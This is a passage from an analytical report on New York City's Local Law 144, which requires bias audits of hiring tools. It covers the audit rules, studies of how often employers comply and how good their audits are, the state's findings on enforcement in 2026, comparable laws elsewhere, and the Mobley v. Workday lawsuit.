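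The audit must normally use historical data, which may be pooled from several employers. An employer can rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. Test data is allowed only when there is too little historical data. For example, DCWP says that an employer with enough records from three years of use may use its own data or pooled data, but not test data.

The rules set no minimum for an employer's share of the pooled data. Suppose a vendor's other customers assessed 50,000 men and 50,000 women, and selected 50% of the men and 48% of the women. Another employer then adds data on 100 men, of whom it selected 50, and 100 women, of whom it selected 20. That employer's own impact ratio is 0.40, but the pooled ratio stays at 0.96, and the employer can post the pooled figure as its audit result.

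### Publication, notice and fines

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the latest audit, or a clearly labelled link to it, in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the number of people, rate and impact ratio for each group. The employer must also state when it began using the tool, and keep all this online for at least six months after it last uses the tool.

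An employer must tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process or a disability accommodation. Nothing in the rules obliges an employer to offer another selection process, though some summaries of the law describe a right to opt out.

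The penalty schedule in the Rules of the City of New York sets a fine of $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 for each one after that. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so 30 days of use could cost $43,725. A missing notice is also a separate violation, though it isn't clear whether the employer pays once or for every candidate.

### No pass mark

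Local Law 144 requires an employer to measure bias and publish the result, but sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. In one of DCWP's examples, an imaginary employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". 75% of Hispanic men score above the median compared with 25% of Asian women, which gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. White applicants as a group have a ratio of 0.58. The groups are too small to prove much, but even with thousands of applicants, the employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

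Other laws still forbid discrimination. Local Law 144 leaves applicants free to sue, and the city's Commission on Human Rights can enforce its own rules. But nobody has to send the commission an audit with bad results.

The law therefore depends mainly on publicity. Applicants can avoid employers with poor results, and employers may switch to fairer tools to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. This can work only if employers publish audits, applicants find them and the figures are sound.

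### How many employers published audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a job applicant would. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes searching each of 391 employers' websites. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. The researchers also emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

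They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues could not tell whether most employers were breaking the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool wasn't important enough in its decisions to count, or might have done an audit and hidden it. They call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm compliance but not noncompliance. Of the 26 employers that answered the email, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

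Some employers seem to have reached that view after reading the final rules. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports lawyers as saying that clients had put aside audits because their recruiters' judgement counted for more than the tool. This may be true of many employers, but they have an interest in believing it, and nobody routinely checks whether it is true.

The students found the searches frustrating and often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. They mistook some diversity statements and pay reports for audits. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered by the law. If trained students with a checklist struggled, few applicants will find an audit and use it to decide where to apply.

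Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. Most tools may be fair, or employers with bad results may be keeping them private. The researchers calculated that fines could reach at most $547,500 a year, which may be much less than the cost of a discrimination case that a published audit helps to start. They knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, although it might have stopped using the tool. The small number of low ratios is therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

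The study covered only the law's first few months, and employers that recruit Cornell graduates mostly offer professional jobs. Retail and warehouse employers may behave differently.

### What auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists in the second half of 2023. Interviews can't show how common a problem is, and some of the researchers had commented on the draft rules on behalf of civil society groups. But auditors see things that never appear in published reports.

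Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. These accounts support the suspicion that employers publish audits selectively.

The interviewees blamed much of the trouble on the definition of a covered tool, which one said "creates huge loopholes". In public comments on the draft rules, civil society groups wanted to remove the phrase "substantially assist" from the definition because employers could use it to exempt themselves. Industry groups wanted to keep it, and DCWP did.

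Getting data was also difficult because the law puts duties on employers, while vendors often hold the records and are reluctant to release them. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also hindered access.

Some auditors inferred applicants' race and sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on sex and assumed half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Labeling applicants' sex at random like this would hide almost any gap between men and women.

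An auditor also said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that gave the best results, since DCWP said little about sampling. Some early audits were done by another department of the same company. The final rules prohibit this by barring independent auditors from having an employment relationship with the employer.

### What the published audits contained

The largest study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), examined the audits themselves. The team, which included American Civil Liberties Union staff, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. These contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and, where the report named it, one type of job.

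In the later study, which covered many more audits, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The Cornell figure of nine out of 386 (2.3%) counts individual ratios rather than audits. If each of the 23 ratios in a full audit had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, independently of the others, about 41% of audits would contain at least one.

All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not from comparing men with women, which fits what Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics data. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern. Many groups in these audits are small, so some low ratios will be due to chance.

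Employers did not know the race or sex of some applicants in 83% of the audits, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, depending on which groups the unlabelled applicants belonged to. This worst case is unlikely, because it puts every unlabelled applicant in one group. When the team assumed that the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, the figure fell to 28%. Both figures include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published, so neither is a count of hidden failures, but they show that many of the audits can't rule out a low ratio.

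### Invented scores and vanishing reports

Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data. In some of these, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores favour no group, so the results could not show whether the tool was biased. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

Most reports used historical data, but readers often couldn't tell which employers it came from. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue tools that appeared to share some of the same results. The rules on pooling employers' data may allow this, but someone applying to JetBlue can't tell how much of the audit describes JetBlue's own hiring.

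Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, so it shouldn't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had left some groups out when choosing the comparison group. This can inflate the other groups' ratios.

The law also requires the date on which the employer started using the tool, but the team couldn't find it for 86% of the audits. Some employers and auditors replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared. The team found a matching 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using their tools, but others may have missed the yearly audit.

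Companies still made broad claims. One vendor said its audit had ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each demographic group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' groups were unknown, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future audit laws. Among the most useful are that:

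- employers should register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, and the agency should publish all audits in one place;
- old reports should stay online in a standard format that computers can read, with the tool's version number;
- auditors should report results for people who didn't state their group, and the range that the missing answers allow;
- auditors should explain how they combined data, and measure gaps throughout the range of scores instead of only at the median;
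- agencies should set clear penalties for missing audits and visibly enforce them.

A public register would cost little and save everyone the search. It wouldn't solve null compliance alone, because an employer that considers its tool exempt would not register it. A better law would also make every employer that uses a scoring tool file a short statement of how it uses the score and why it thinks it does or doesn't need an audit. The agency could then check a sample of these statements.

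### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and it received only two about hiring tools in that time, Hoodline (2026) reports. One reason is that the city's 311 helpline often failed to pass complaints on. When state auditors made test calls to the helpline, 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

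DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the companies' audits, the independence of their auditors, the data and the public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCWP had a workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it had not made proper use of either.

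The 17 are only potential violations, and one company may account for several. But all 32 companies had published something, so the review provides little information about employers that use a covered tool and have published nothing. Those employers may be the worst offenders.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, check the yearly audits and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to investigate fully the problems that the state's auditors had found, or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Without such a process, the fact that DCWP has seen few violations is weak evidence that they are rare.

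Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller's office later found that DCWP could do so but rarely did. If the Comptroller's office is right, the city could greatly improve enforcement without changing the law.

### Enforcement in 2026

After Zohran Mamdani was elected mayor, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner. In April, Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) advised companies to reassess their compliance. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November the department had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to, among other things, list their automated hiring tools.

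Levine said in a speech shortly before an October City Council hearing on AI that the city would emphasise enforcing its existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. But hiring tools are one of many concerns for the department, and much of its recent work has been on prices, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

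The New York City Council has not fixed the law's main weaknesses either. Its *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit rules for other employers.

### The case for the law

The law's defenders can point out that somebody had to go first. One of the auditors in Groves and colleagues' study compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. The city also had limited options, because many vendors are outside its jurisdiction and it could put duties only on employers that hire there.

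Some companies changed their behaviour. Auditors said the law had prompted clients to document their AI systems and had given ordinary staff a reason to ask how their company used AI. One employer told the Cornell team that it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that other employers were also avoiding the tools, even though the city had taken no enforcement action. Whether avoiding the tools helped applicants depends on what replaced them, since recruiters can also be biased and their decisions don't have to be audited.

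The strongest argument for the law is that outsiders can now study its failures. Before 2023, they had hardly any results from commercial hiring tools. Researchers now have a dataset of 116 audits, and other lawmakers can see which of the law's rules didn't work.

This is a good defence of the law as an experiment but a weak defence of it as protection for applicants. None of the studies measured whether hiring became fairer, and the available audits are too few and too selective to show it. The auditors who praised the law's effect on company culture also earn money from the work it creates.

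### What other laws require

Few other lawmakers have copied the independent audit. The table shows what the main alternatives require of hiring tools.

| Law | Independent audit, self-assessment or neither | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent audit | In force since July 2023 |
| EU AI Act | Self-assessment by the provider | Applies to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 |
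| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Self-assessment by the deployer | Postponed in 2025, so employers should check the current text |
| California's employment rules | Neither | In force since October 2025 |
| California's privacy rules | Self-assessment by the employer | In force since January 2026, with later deadlines for existing uses |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Neither | AI amendments in force since January 2026 |
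| US federal law | Neither | Discrimination law applies, but federal agencies are retreating from disparate impact |

The EU's system is more demanding than New York City's in some ways. The provider of a hiring tool will have to manage risks, check its data for bias and prepare technical documents before selling the tool in the EU. But providers of hiring tools confirm for themselves that they have met these requirements, without an outside assessor. Regulators can inspect the documents later, and how well the system works will depend largely on whether they do.

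Colorado's act, as passed, required deployers to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They could do the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it. Groves and colleagues note that the state's separate rules on algorithms in insurance, in force since November 2023, do not require independent audits either.

California's employment rules confirm that discrimination law covers automated tools and require employers to keep records for four years. They do not require testing, but a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and what it did about the results. This gives employers a reason to do good audits, since a poor one will be of little help in court. The state's privacy rules require larger businesses to assess the risks of using personal data for decisions such as hiring. Those already using such tools have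 until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's employers as facing "an increasingly complex compliance landscape". AB 1405 and SB 813 regulate auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

Illinois's amended law requires employers to tell people when they use AI in employment decisions and forbids uses that discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). It doesn't require anyone to measure discrimination. Local Law 144 does, but it doesn't ban the discrimination that an audit might find. A law that did both would be stronger, because audit results could be used as evidence to enforce the ban.

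Federal law has never required bias audits, but the threat of federal enforcement used to give employers a reason to test their tools. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases a low priority, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declared the EEOC's approach unconstitutional. These changes also weaken New York City's law, under which publishing a low impact ratio was supposed to be risky partly because the EEOC might act on it. The risk now comes mainly from state and city agencies and from applicants who sue.

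### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important of those lawsuits is *Mobley v. Workday*, which Derek Mobley filed in a federal court in California in 2023. He alleges that screening tools made by Workday, a personnel-software company, discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

Two rulings have made the case important beyond his own applications. In July 2024 the judge accepted that Workday could be liable as its customers' agent, whereas Local Law 144 puts no duties on vendors. In May 2025 the judge conditionally certified a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over, which lets people in a similar position receive notice of the case and join it, though the judge can still split them up later. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* explains that certification widens the exchange of evidence and raises the pressure to settle before anyone has decided whether the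 claims are true.

Unlike Local Law 144, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence, pay damages and change a tool. But lawsuits are slow, and nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. The court won't make Workday hand over its customers' data, so even the people suing may struggle to get the records an auditor would need.

An audit under Local Law 144 would not have settled the collective claim, which is about age, because the law does not require audits to test for age bias. An employer could post a compliant audit every year and still have no evidence to show a court that its tool treats older applicants fairly.
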